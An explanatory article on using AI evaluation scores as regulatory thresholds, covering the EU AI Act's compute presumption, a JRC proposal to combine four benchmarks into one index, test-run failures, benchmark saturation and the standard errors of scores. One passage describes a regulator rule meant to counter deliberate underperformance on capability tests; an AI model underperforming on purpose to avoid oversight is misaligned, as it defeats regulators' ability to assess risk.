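# Contesting the validity of evaluation scores used as regulatory capability thresholds

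## Rules that attach duties to what a model can do

Some AI laws and company policies place heavier duties on a developer once its model reaches a certain level of ability. They mostly concern general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Their drafters worry that the most able of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or that the models' own errors could do serious harm. Applying such a rule requires finding out what a model can do. The natural way to do this is a capability evaluation, a test that estimates how well a model performs a kind of task and gives the result as a number, called the score.

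Suppose a rule applies to models that score at least 60 out of 100 on a set of programming and science tasks, and a new model scores 61. The developer objects that a dozen of the tasks have faulty answer keys and that the model scored 58 when the developer's own staff reran the test. The regulator replies that it published the test long ago and that 61 is above the threshold. The developer will have considerably fewer duties if it wins the dispute. If it loses, it must carry out further testing, report serious incidents and guard its model more closely, and it faces fines if it does these things badly.

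The rule's trigger is the condition that brings the duties into force. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the rule imposes more duties on the developer, and the cut-off is the score that represents that level on this particular scale, here 60. The developer's second run, which scored 58, raises a question of reliability, which is how little a score changes when someone repeats the same test under the same conditions. The faulty answer keys raise a question of validity, which is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the capability the rule names. A model that has memorised the answers may score 95 every time, which makes the test very reliable but gives the regulator almost no information about that capability. Repeating a test helps answer a complaint about reliability but does little to answer one about validity, so the two complaints need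 different evidence.

The case is invented. As of early October 2026, no law in force appears to set a numerical cut-off on a capability evaluation, so much of the argument about such cut-offs concerns rules that officials and researchers are still designing. Lawmakers have been cautious partly because of the state of the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which experts prepared at the request of the state's governor, lists the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation among the field's weak foundations. It still calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", since a law needs some way to determine whom it covers.

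### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Legislators can avoid testing by counting something easier, as the European Union's AI Act does with training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. A model with such capabilities is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model), and its provider has heavier duties. The compute threshold for a general-purpose model is a hundred times lower, at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page.

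Compute has advantages as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and the figure does not depend on who asks the model which questions. The Act's notification rule relies on this by requiring the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Some accounting problems remain, though they are simpler than a dispute over what a test measures. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which carries part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes computation for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so the provider has to decide which of its computing jobs served to enhance the model.

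The weakness of this threshold is that it measures compute, which is an input to training, rather than capability itself. The same recital describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and only according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold fails in both directions. A developer with efficient methods may build a very capable model below 10^25, and the rule then misses a model that is above the capability threshold (a missed trigger). A model that crosses 10^25 may by now be ordinary, and treating it as exceptional is a false trigger.

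Recent attention has focused mostly on the false triggers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi describes this as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. Both sides have a case, since developers planning a training run want to know which duties will follow, and a regulator with a small staff has little use for a long list of unremarkable models.

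Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt the ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient, highly capable ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers provide for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. In the EU, the obvious replacement, or at least companion, is a measurement of capability itself.

### Capability named in the law

The compute figure is only a shortcut to a test already in the Act. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model is a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models.) Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". The definition is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus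 on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026.

This definition compares a model with other models, but it does not specify how many count as the most advanced, or who records their capabilities and with which tests. Because "capabilities" is plural, it is also unclear how to classify a model that equals the leaders in mathematics but lags well behind them in programming. Read strictly, the definition covers only models at the very top, so a strong model could fall outside the class because a rival released a better one the week before. A looser reading includes all models near the frontier, but someone must then decide how near a model has to be. The European Commission's published questions and answers on general-purpose models tie systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", which confirms that the standard changes over time but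 leaves open how close to the frontier a model must be.

Any benchmark cut-off would have to change as this standard changes. It would also have to satisfy the recital, under which thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This is a demanding validity requirement, because a test that predicts programming ability well may predict risk badly. According to the recital, the full range of a model's capabilities may also become clearer only after release, when other companies start building on it, so a pre-release score could be too low even if nobody was at fault.

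The Act leaves it to the Commission to fill the gap. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that lets it change or complete parts of a law without reopening the whole. One published European proposal would use this power to introduce an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score.

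Progress on the delegated act has been slow, and outsiders can see only parts of it. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans for the threshold. The next substantial sign was an internal note on the Commission's priorities for 2026. LexisNexis' February summary of the note, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and "systemic-risk criteria" among the items that the Commission had moved down its list. Benchmarks could fall under either item, because Article 51(3) covers them together with the compute threshold, while an annex to the Act lists them among the criteria for designating individual models. LexisNexis cautioned that a lower priority might not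 rule out adoption within the year.

By May the Commission's page on obligations described the compute threshold as "currently under review", and the official text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 and gives no benchmark figure. There seem to be no reports of an adopted act since then, but that doesn't prove none exists. Even an act adopted in September would not normally be in force before December, because the European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

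A score can also already matter in the EU when the Commission designates a model as a systemic-risk model by individual decision. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models). Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision. One is benchmarks and capability evaluations; the others are the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. Only the market reach criterion includes a figure. The Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. Officials therefore weigh a benchmark score alongside other evidence, and a provider who disputes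 the score is disputing one part of an overall judgement.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers also write capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. American state legislatures have built on this practice. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills in Illinois and New York that would require frontier companies to adopt and publish protocols against the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both since enacted, also rely on safety frameworks that developers write and publish.

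A law of this kind can leave it largely to the developer to choose the test, set the level that counts as dangerous and interpret the result. The developer then has little reason to contest a score it produced against a threshold it set, and if the result is unclear, it can treat the model as dangerous as a precaution. A challenge is more likely to come from an outsider who suspects that the score is too low.

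Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. They also noted that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential material. They propose independent auditing with deep access, in which auditors may define the metrics themselves instead of checking the ones the company picked. They also ask auditors to safeguard the validity of evaluations, and would give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors before the conclusions are final. These opportunities are a modest version of the right that the developer with 61 points would want, although they would apply to an audit report and not a legal classification.

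### Tests run by governments

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its powers under Article 92 to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, with access through a programming interface or, if necessary, to the source code. It may do so to check whether a provider complies with its duties when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. An evaluation could also affect whether a model is placed in that class. If the scientific panel has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, it can alert the Commission, which may then use the same powers to investigate.

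The consequences of a government test depend on judgement. Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures where an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", and where necessary it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No score fixes the point at which concern becomes serious. A developer facing such a request could therefore challenge more than a single number, but it could not point to a published cut-off and show that its model had stayed below it.

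It is uncertain how often the AI Office will run such tests. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation.

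### What classification costs a provider

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must normally keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models classified as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models.

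Entering the systemic-risk class adds more duties for providers of open models than for other providers. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the parameters public is exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. It loses both exemptions once the model is in the systemic-risk class.

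Classifying models by score is slightly awkward because the duty to evaluate to a high standard arises only after classification. A model near the threshold may therefore have rather limited test results when it is classified. The basic documentation must include the results of the provider's own evaluation, but the Act requires a detailed account of evaluation strategies, criteria and metrics only for systemic-risk models.

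Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and reported that X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. A company that has not signed the code must show that it complies by other adequate means, or that it conforms to a European standard once one exists.

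Providers have faced fines since August for breaching their duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million; for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, 3% is €300 million. Having a capable model is not itself a breach, and a provider can contest its model's classification through procedures in Article 52. But a provider that relies on its own reading of the evidence and does not notify the Commission takes a considerable risk. If the Commission later shows that the model had belonged in the class from the start, the provider may have breached the notification rule and several Article 55 duties at once.

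## Turning benchmark results into one score with a cut-off

The Act names no method for measuring high-impact capabilities. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren suggest combining a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score and comparing that score with a cut-off. They leave open whether this method would qualify as a suitable technical tool under Article 51. They wrote the proposal as an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025. The JRC's editors state that the study's recommendations do not represent the Commission's position.

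### From four tests to one number

The suggested basket contains six public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, across many academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test models as agents, which use tools to work through longer software or machine-learning tasks.

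To qualify for the basket, a benchmark should be widely accepted (more than 100 citations is one suggested sign) and should measure general ability or add a skill that the other tests miss. It should also leave room for the best models to improve. Running it should take no more than about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's work, so the proposal includes only subsets of the two agent benchmarks. The questions should be public if providers are to test their own models. In a dispute, a provider can then rerun the test and check the regulator's figure. But public questions can end up in training data, so the proposal also allows hidden test sets, which a provider could not check alone.

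The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, so it does not measure agent ability. The paper runs these benchmarks on 33 models and puts the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It then standardises each column by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its spread, which puts all the benchmarks on a common scale.

The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the columns that varies most across the models. This combination is called the first principal component. When models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, it works much like an overall grade.

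The approach comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), in which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied it to 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family of similarly trained models, it rose in step with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. The 10^25 threshold does not account for this difference, so the component is an attractive replacement.

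In the JRC table the first component explains less of the variation, 69%. Four unrelated tests would give a figure near 25%, so the common factor is strong. But the index omits almost a third of the variation between models, including much of what makes one model better at mathematics and another at programming.

Let P, G, M and H stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula is then:

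score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Once results are standardised, the four tests contribute almost equally to the score, with shares between 23% and 26%. The printed weights differ more because models' results are closer together on some tests than on others. GPQA-diamond has the narrowest spread, so one percentage point there adds 0.033 to the score, compared with 0.020 on HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 sets the average of the 33 models to zero. The score therefore has no natural unit and describes a model's position relative to this group.

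For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the calculation is:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 = 0.98

The paper's table gives 0.993, presumably calculated with unrounded weights. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but a legal rule would have to specify the rounding because a model could score between the two figures.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index score |
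|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large (2411) | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 | −1.752 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |
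| QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.805 | −3.477 |

### Choosing the cut-off and screening models

The formula ranks models, but someone must still decide which score marks the start of the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator pick a reference model it considers borderline and use that model's score as the cut-off. They use GPT-4o as an illustration, which gives a cut-off of about 0.99, and call the choice arbitrary. By July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They say the enforcement authority should make the actual choice, based on legal, policy and risk considerations. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a companion study by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) on which models count as general-purpose, also leaves the numerical thresholds to others. A provider could accept the statistics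 and still object to the choice of reference model, and better data would not settle that objection.

Nine of the 33 models reach the GPT-4o cut-off, and a plain average of the four results selects the same nine. The paper proposes a simplified version along these lines, with a final score between 0 and 1, and predicts that it would lose very little. The simpler version would probably suit a legal rule better, because a provider or a judge could check it by hand and nobody would have to defend the choice of a principal component.

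To save effort, the authors would screen models in three steps, with illustrative percentages:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is presumed to lack high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

In the paper's table, 14 models would pass the first step. The rule for the second step does not make clear whether a model fails if it misses one of the two minimums or only if it misses both. Eleven models pass on the strict reading and 13 on the lenient one. The difference affects models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5. All nine models above the cut-off pass on either reading, so the screen does no harm in this example, but the ambiguity would matter to a provider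 whose model scores near a minimum.

Under the paper's proposal, the regulator would specify how providers run the tests and could overrule a provider's result. If the regulator gets substantially better performance from the model with the methods the provider said it used, the regulator's figure takes precedence. This rule is meant to deal with deliberate underperformance, and it can only raise a score. The proposal has no matching rule for a provider who believes an official score is too high, and it does not define "substantially".

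### When a test run goes wrong

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, scored −2.66 on the index and came 31st of 33. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, came fifth with 1.83. According to the paper, R1 constantly ran out of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, before it could submit an answer. A limit in the test's set-up therefore lowered R1's score as if it were a lack of ability.

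The fault is fairly easy to spot in the raw results. GPQA-diamond questions have four options, so random guessing gives about 25%, but R1 scored only 7.1%. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 1.5% on the same questions but 80.5% on HumanEval, which suggests a similar failure. The paper acknowledges that there may be other unidentified cases.

The table also has odd results in the other direction. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. This may be one of a small number of missing entries that were filled with estimates derived from the rest of the table, but those estimates are not marked. Any such error also affects other models' scores, because the averages, spreads and weights in the formula all come from the same 33 rows.

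The authors call the table a proof of concept with many known failures and write that a real implementation would have to be far more rigorous, so none of this discredits them. But the R1 case reveals a weakness in the proposed procedure. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended its assessment at the first screening step, so no later test would have exposed the mistake. The regulator's power to overrule might not have helped either, because it applies to a rerun with the provider's stated methods, and a rerun with the same token limit would probably produce the same low score.

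The measurement instructions don't close this gap. For the four question-and-answer tests, they require the model to reason in writing before it answers, without worked examples in the prompt. They also fix the number of runs (one for MMLU-Pro, three with the scores averaged for the others) and the setting that controls randomness, but they include no token limit. A regulator could add one, or could supply a complete software implementation, as the paper suggests. It could also require a check for unanswered questions before anyone relies on a score, which would take little effort and would have caught R1.

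Here the error favoured the provider. A provider that received a score of −2.66 for a strong model would have no legal reason to complain, so a system that relies on providers to challenge wrong scores would tend to miss such errors. Someone else, such as the AI Office or its scientific panel, would have to look for missed triggers.

### When the cut-off moves and the model does not

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review the benchmarks, the cut-off and the measurement instructions every six months. Each new cut-off would fall between the least capable model that still counts as most advanced and the most capable model that no longer does.

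If the regulator had replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview as its reference model, the cut-off would have risen from 0.99 to 2.79, and seven of the nine models, including GPT-4o, would have left the class. Their providers would no longer have been obliged to assess and reduce those models' systemic risks, even though the models' abilities and the harm somebody could do with them would not have changed.

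This result follows from the Act's relative definition. It keeps the class small and spares providers of ageing models some expensive work. It is harder to defend if the purpose is to control dangerous abilities, because a model that could help with a cyberattack in January can still do so in July. A fixed cut-off would suit that purpose better, but it would gradually cover more ordinary models, as the compute threshold has done.

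The Act's procedures are also poorly suited to a moving cut-off. If every update needed a delegated act, with up to six months of scrutiny, a new cut-off might take effect just as the next was due. The European Commission's *Article 52* page states that the provider of an individually designated model may request reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. A higher cut-off looks like a new reason, but the provision does not mention that case.

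Changing the benchmarks can also move an unchanged model into the class. Mistral Large scored 0.942 in the table, just short of GPT-4o, and the gap was small enough that chance could matter. It was behind on three tests and ahead by eight percentage points on MATH-level-5. If the regulator dropped HumanEval, which the authors already suspected was too easy, and kept the other three weights, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o and enter the class. A plain average of the three remaining tests gives the same order. Recalculating the weights might put GPT-4o back ahead.

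According to the paper, updates can be expected mostly to release models, since lowering the cut-off while capabilities keep improving would be counter-intuitive. But the Mistral example shows that a model can also be newly classified without a lower cut-off. In the paper's robustness tests, removing one benchmark at a time changed the order of roughly 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models, which gives some reassurance about the ranking as a whole. However, a classification depends on the order close to the cut-off, where a handful of swaps could matter a great deal to the companies involved.

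### When models reach the top of the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat a benchmark as saturated, and phase it out, once the three most capable models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, good models will score around 95% and may never meet this condition. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore let the regulator set a lower ceiling.

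For example, HumanEval was not saturated under the rule, because its three best results in the table were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. Yet the authors thought it plausible by May 2025 that HumanEval no longer meaningfully separated frontier models. They also thought MMLU-Pro was possibly close to saturation. In their judgment, GPQA-diamond clearly had room left in February 2025, and MATH-level-5 seemed to as well.

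Those judgements are well over a year old, and o3-mini already scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5 when they were made. HumanEval and MATH-level-5 probably no longer distinguish the leading models in October 2026. The agent benchmarks have aged too. OpenAI, which introduced SWE-Bench-verified in 2024, said in February 2026 that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

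The formula's maximum score is 4.90, which would require perfect results on all four tests. By early 2025, o3-mini had reached 3.11, so later models, however capable, can score at most 1.79 points higher. This limit matters little while the cut-off stays near 0.99, because the tests can still separate weak models from strong ones. It becomes a serious problem when the cut-off rises to follow the most advanced models. Their scores would be nearly identical, and a few questions with faulty answer keys could decide which side of the legal cut-off a model falls on.

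Replacing the tests is the obvious remedy, but the selection criteria make it slow. A new benchmark needs time to collect citations and gain general acceptance, and models improve in the meantime. HumanEval had the most citations of the four, with 5,561 in July 2025, but was also the one the authors most suspected of saturation. Harder tests, particularly those for agents, also tend to cost more to run. A regulator that kept strictly to the suggested limits might struggle to find a test that the best models had not already saturated.

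Part of the difficulty comes from the statistical method. The JRC index needs results for every model on every benchmark in the basket, or estimates to fill the gaps, so a new basket means retesting old models. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does not have this requirement. It draws on 41 benchmarks and uses cases where several models were run on the same benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compares the approach to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

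An old model could keep its place on such a scale after its benchmarks had gone out of use, and a new one could take harder tests. The scale would therefore be a better basis for a fixed cut-off than the JRC formula. But providers would find the score harder to verify, because they could not calculate it by putting four results into an equation, and it could shift as Epoch AI added results for other models.

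### A second trigger based on safety tests

Even a good general index could miss a model of middling ability that is unusually willing or able to help with something dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion JRC study by one of the index's three authors, therefore proposes safety benchmarks as a second trigger. These would test directly for harmful behaviour in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Both studies carry a disclaimer that they are not Commission policy.

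Testing would have two tiers. All general-purpose models would go through a cheap capability screen, which could use the benchmark basket, and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold or were intended for high-risk uses would then face more thorough safety tests. It is not entirely clear what happens to the others, because Vanschoren wants to catch dangerous models that are not among the strongest, yet would generally exempt models with low capability scores and no warning signs from the detailed tests. A mediocre model that is unusually capable in biology might therefore be missed, since the quick tests do not cover biology.

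He proposes no formula or cut-off for the safety tests and describes the field as immature. Benchmarks for cybersecurity are fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, and notes that many available evaluations test only narrow behaviours and many contain questions written by models, which can be unreliable. A legal trigger based on safety tests would be closer to the harm the law is concerned with, but for now it would rest on weaker tests than the capability index does. A provider would probably find its scores easier to challenge.

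## How much a score moves when the test is repeated

A developer that disputes a score can begin by running the test again. In the invented case of the 60-point cut-off, the regulator's run gave 61 and the developer's gave 58. If the test has 100 tasks, the two runs differ by three tasks, which could easily be luck. If it has 10,000, they differ by 300, and the two sides more likely set up the test differently.

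A score's standard error is the typical size of its chance error. Developers often publish scores without one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that the industry prints the highest score in bold but does not necessarily test whether the lead is statistically significant. Omitting the standard error matters more under a legal cut-off, because some models will score close to it, and a lucky or unlucky run could decide which duties a company has.

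### Sources of chance error

A test contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked, and a different selection would suit a given model slightly better or worse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, so that B leads on every rerun, a new set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better.

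A language model's answers also vary because it normally chooses each word partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang calls this variation prediction noise. Testers can reduce it by averaging several runs of the same questions, but they need more questions to reduce data noise.

Miller advises against removing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so that every rerun gives nearly the same score. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At zero temperature, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the smallest variance (the square of the standard error) that testers can reach. In another example, lowering the temperature raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, although the model has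 not changed. Hobbhahn and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the temperature at 1 in their JRC proposal.

Open-ended answers need a grader, often a second language model, and its mistakes are another source of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a grader by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The reported score is then (0.95 × 60%) + (0.20 × 40%), or 65%. Repeating the test would not reveal this five-point error, because the same grader tends to make the same mistakes.

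If people check a sample of the grader's decisions, a regulator can estimate the two rates and correct the score. The interval around the corrected score should include the sample's own chance error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. A correction worked out on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's. Multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with automatic checks largely avoid these problems, so the JRC index is less exposed to them than a trigger based on open-ended safety tests would be.

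### Calculating the standard error

When every answer is simply right or wrong, Miller's formula for the standard error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of independent questions. Halving it therefore takes four times as many questions. HumanEval has 164 questions, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 42% to 58%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

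The formula gives too small an error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail all of them at once, so they carry less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller corrects for this as follows:

clustered error² = standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

In this formula, sᵢ and sⱼ are the results on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average result, and the sum covers all such pairs, counting each in both orders. If a model tends to pass or fail whole groups together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which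 has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled, while on another reading test it rose by only 10%.

Small tests need a different correction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true success rates and counted how often the intervals contained them. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It also has zero width when a model answers every question correctly, which wrongly implies that a perfect score on even 20 questions leaves no uncertainty. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

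This correction changes little for GPT-4o's results on the four tests in the JRC example. Its HumanEval interval moves from 86–95% to 85–94%, and its GPQA-diamond interval hardly moves. The correction would matter more for the agent tests, since the suggested subset of SWE-Bench-verified has only 50 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved 25 of the 50 would have a Wilson interval of 37% to 63%. If it solved all 50, the ordinary formula would give an error of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%.

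### Comparing two models on the same questions

The proposed cut-off is the score of a reference model, so classifying another model amounts to comparing the two. If both take the same test, some of the chance error cancels out, since an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Miller gives the error of the difference between models A and B as:

error of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

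SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors, and r is the correlation between the models' results question by question. Wang calculated that if testers ignore the pairing, two models that score around 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

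Miller's sample-size formula suggests that tests as small as those in the JRC basket cannot reliably distinguish models with similar scores. Detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time would take about 969 questions, even with no run-to-run variation, and GPQA-diamond has about 198. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, the smallest difference that testers would reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. With the three runs that the JRC proposal prescribes, the same formula gives about 9.4 points.

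A regulator can use pairing only if it has both models' results on every question, and the JRC table gives only averages. Publishing the results for each question would take very little effort and would let a provider check the comparison as well as the score.

### The chance error in the JRC index

Hobbhahn and colleagues give no standard error for their index and do not state how many questions each test contains. HumanEval is well documented as having 164, and the usual versions of the other tests have about 12,032 (MMLU-Pro), 198 (GPQA-diamond) and 1,324 (MATH-level-5). The table supports the figure for GPQA-diamond, because 31 of the 33 results match a whole number of correct answers out of 198 after rounding. For example, GPT-4o's 43.9% corresponds to 87 correct answers. This pattern also suggests that each model took that test once, not three times.

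The next table calculates GPT-4o's error on each benchmark and multiplies it by the benchmark's weight in the index formula.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o result | Standard error (points) | Error on the index | Share of index variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.7% |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 | 0.115 | 80.5% |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 | 0.032 | 6.0% |
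| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 | 0.046 | 12.8% |

If all the questions are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the four squared errors, or 0.13. GPT-4o's score of 0.993 therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 1.24. Three other models in the table score within that range: Qwen2.5-72B (1.108), Mistral Large (0.942) and GPT-4o mini (0.798). Amazon's Nova Pro, at 0.739, falls just outside.

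Most of the error comes from GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight in the formula and very few questions. Each question is worth 0.017 on the index. Mistral Large answered 83 correctly, and four more correct answers would have put it above GPT-4o. MMLU-Pro has about 60 times as many questions and contributes almost nothing to the error, so adding more would barely reduce it. A regulator that wanted a steadier index would need more hard science questions or a smaller weight on the existing ones.

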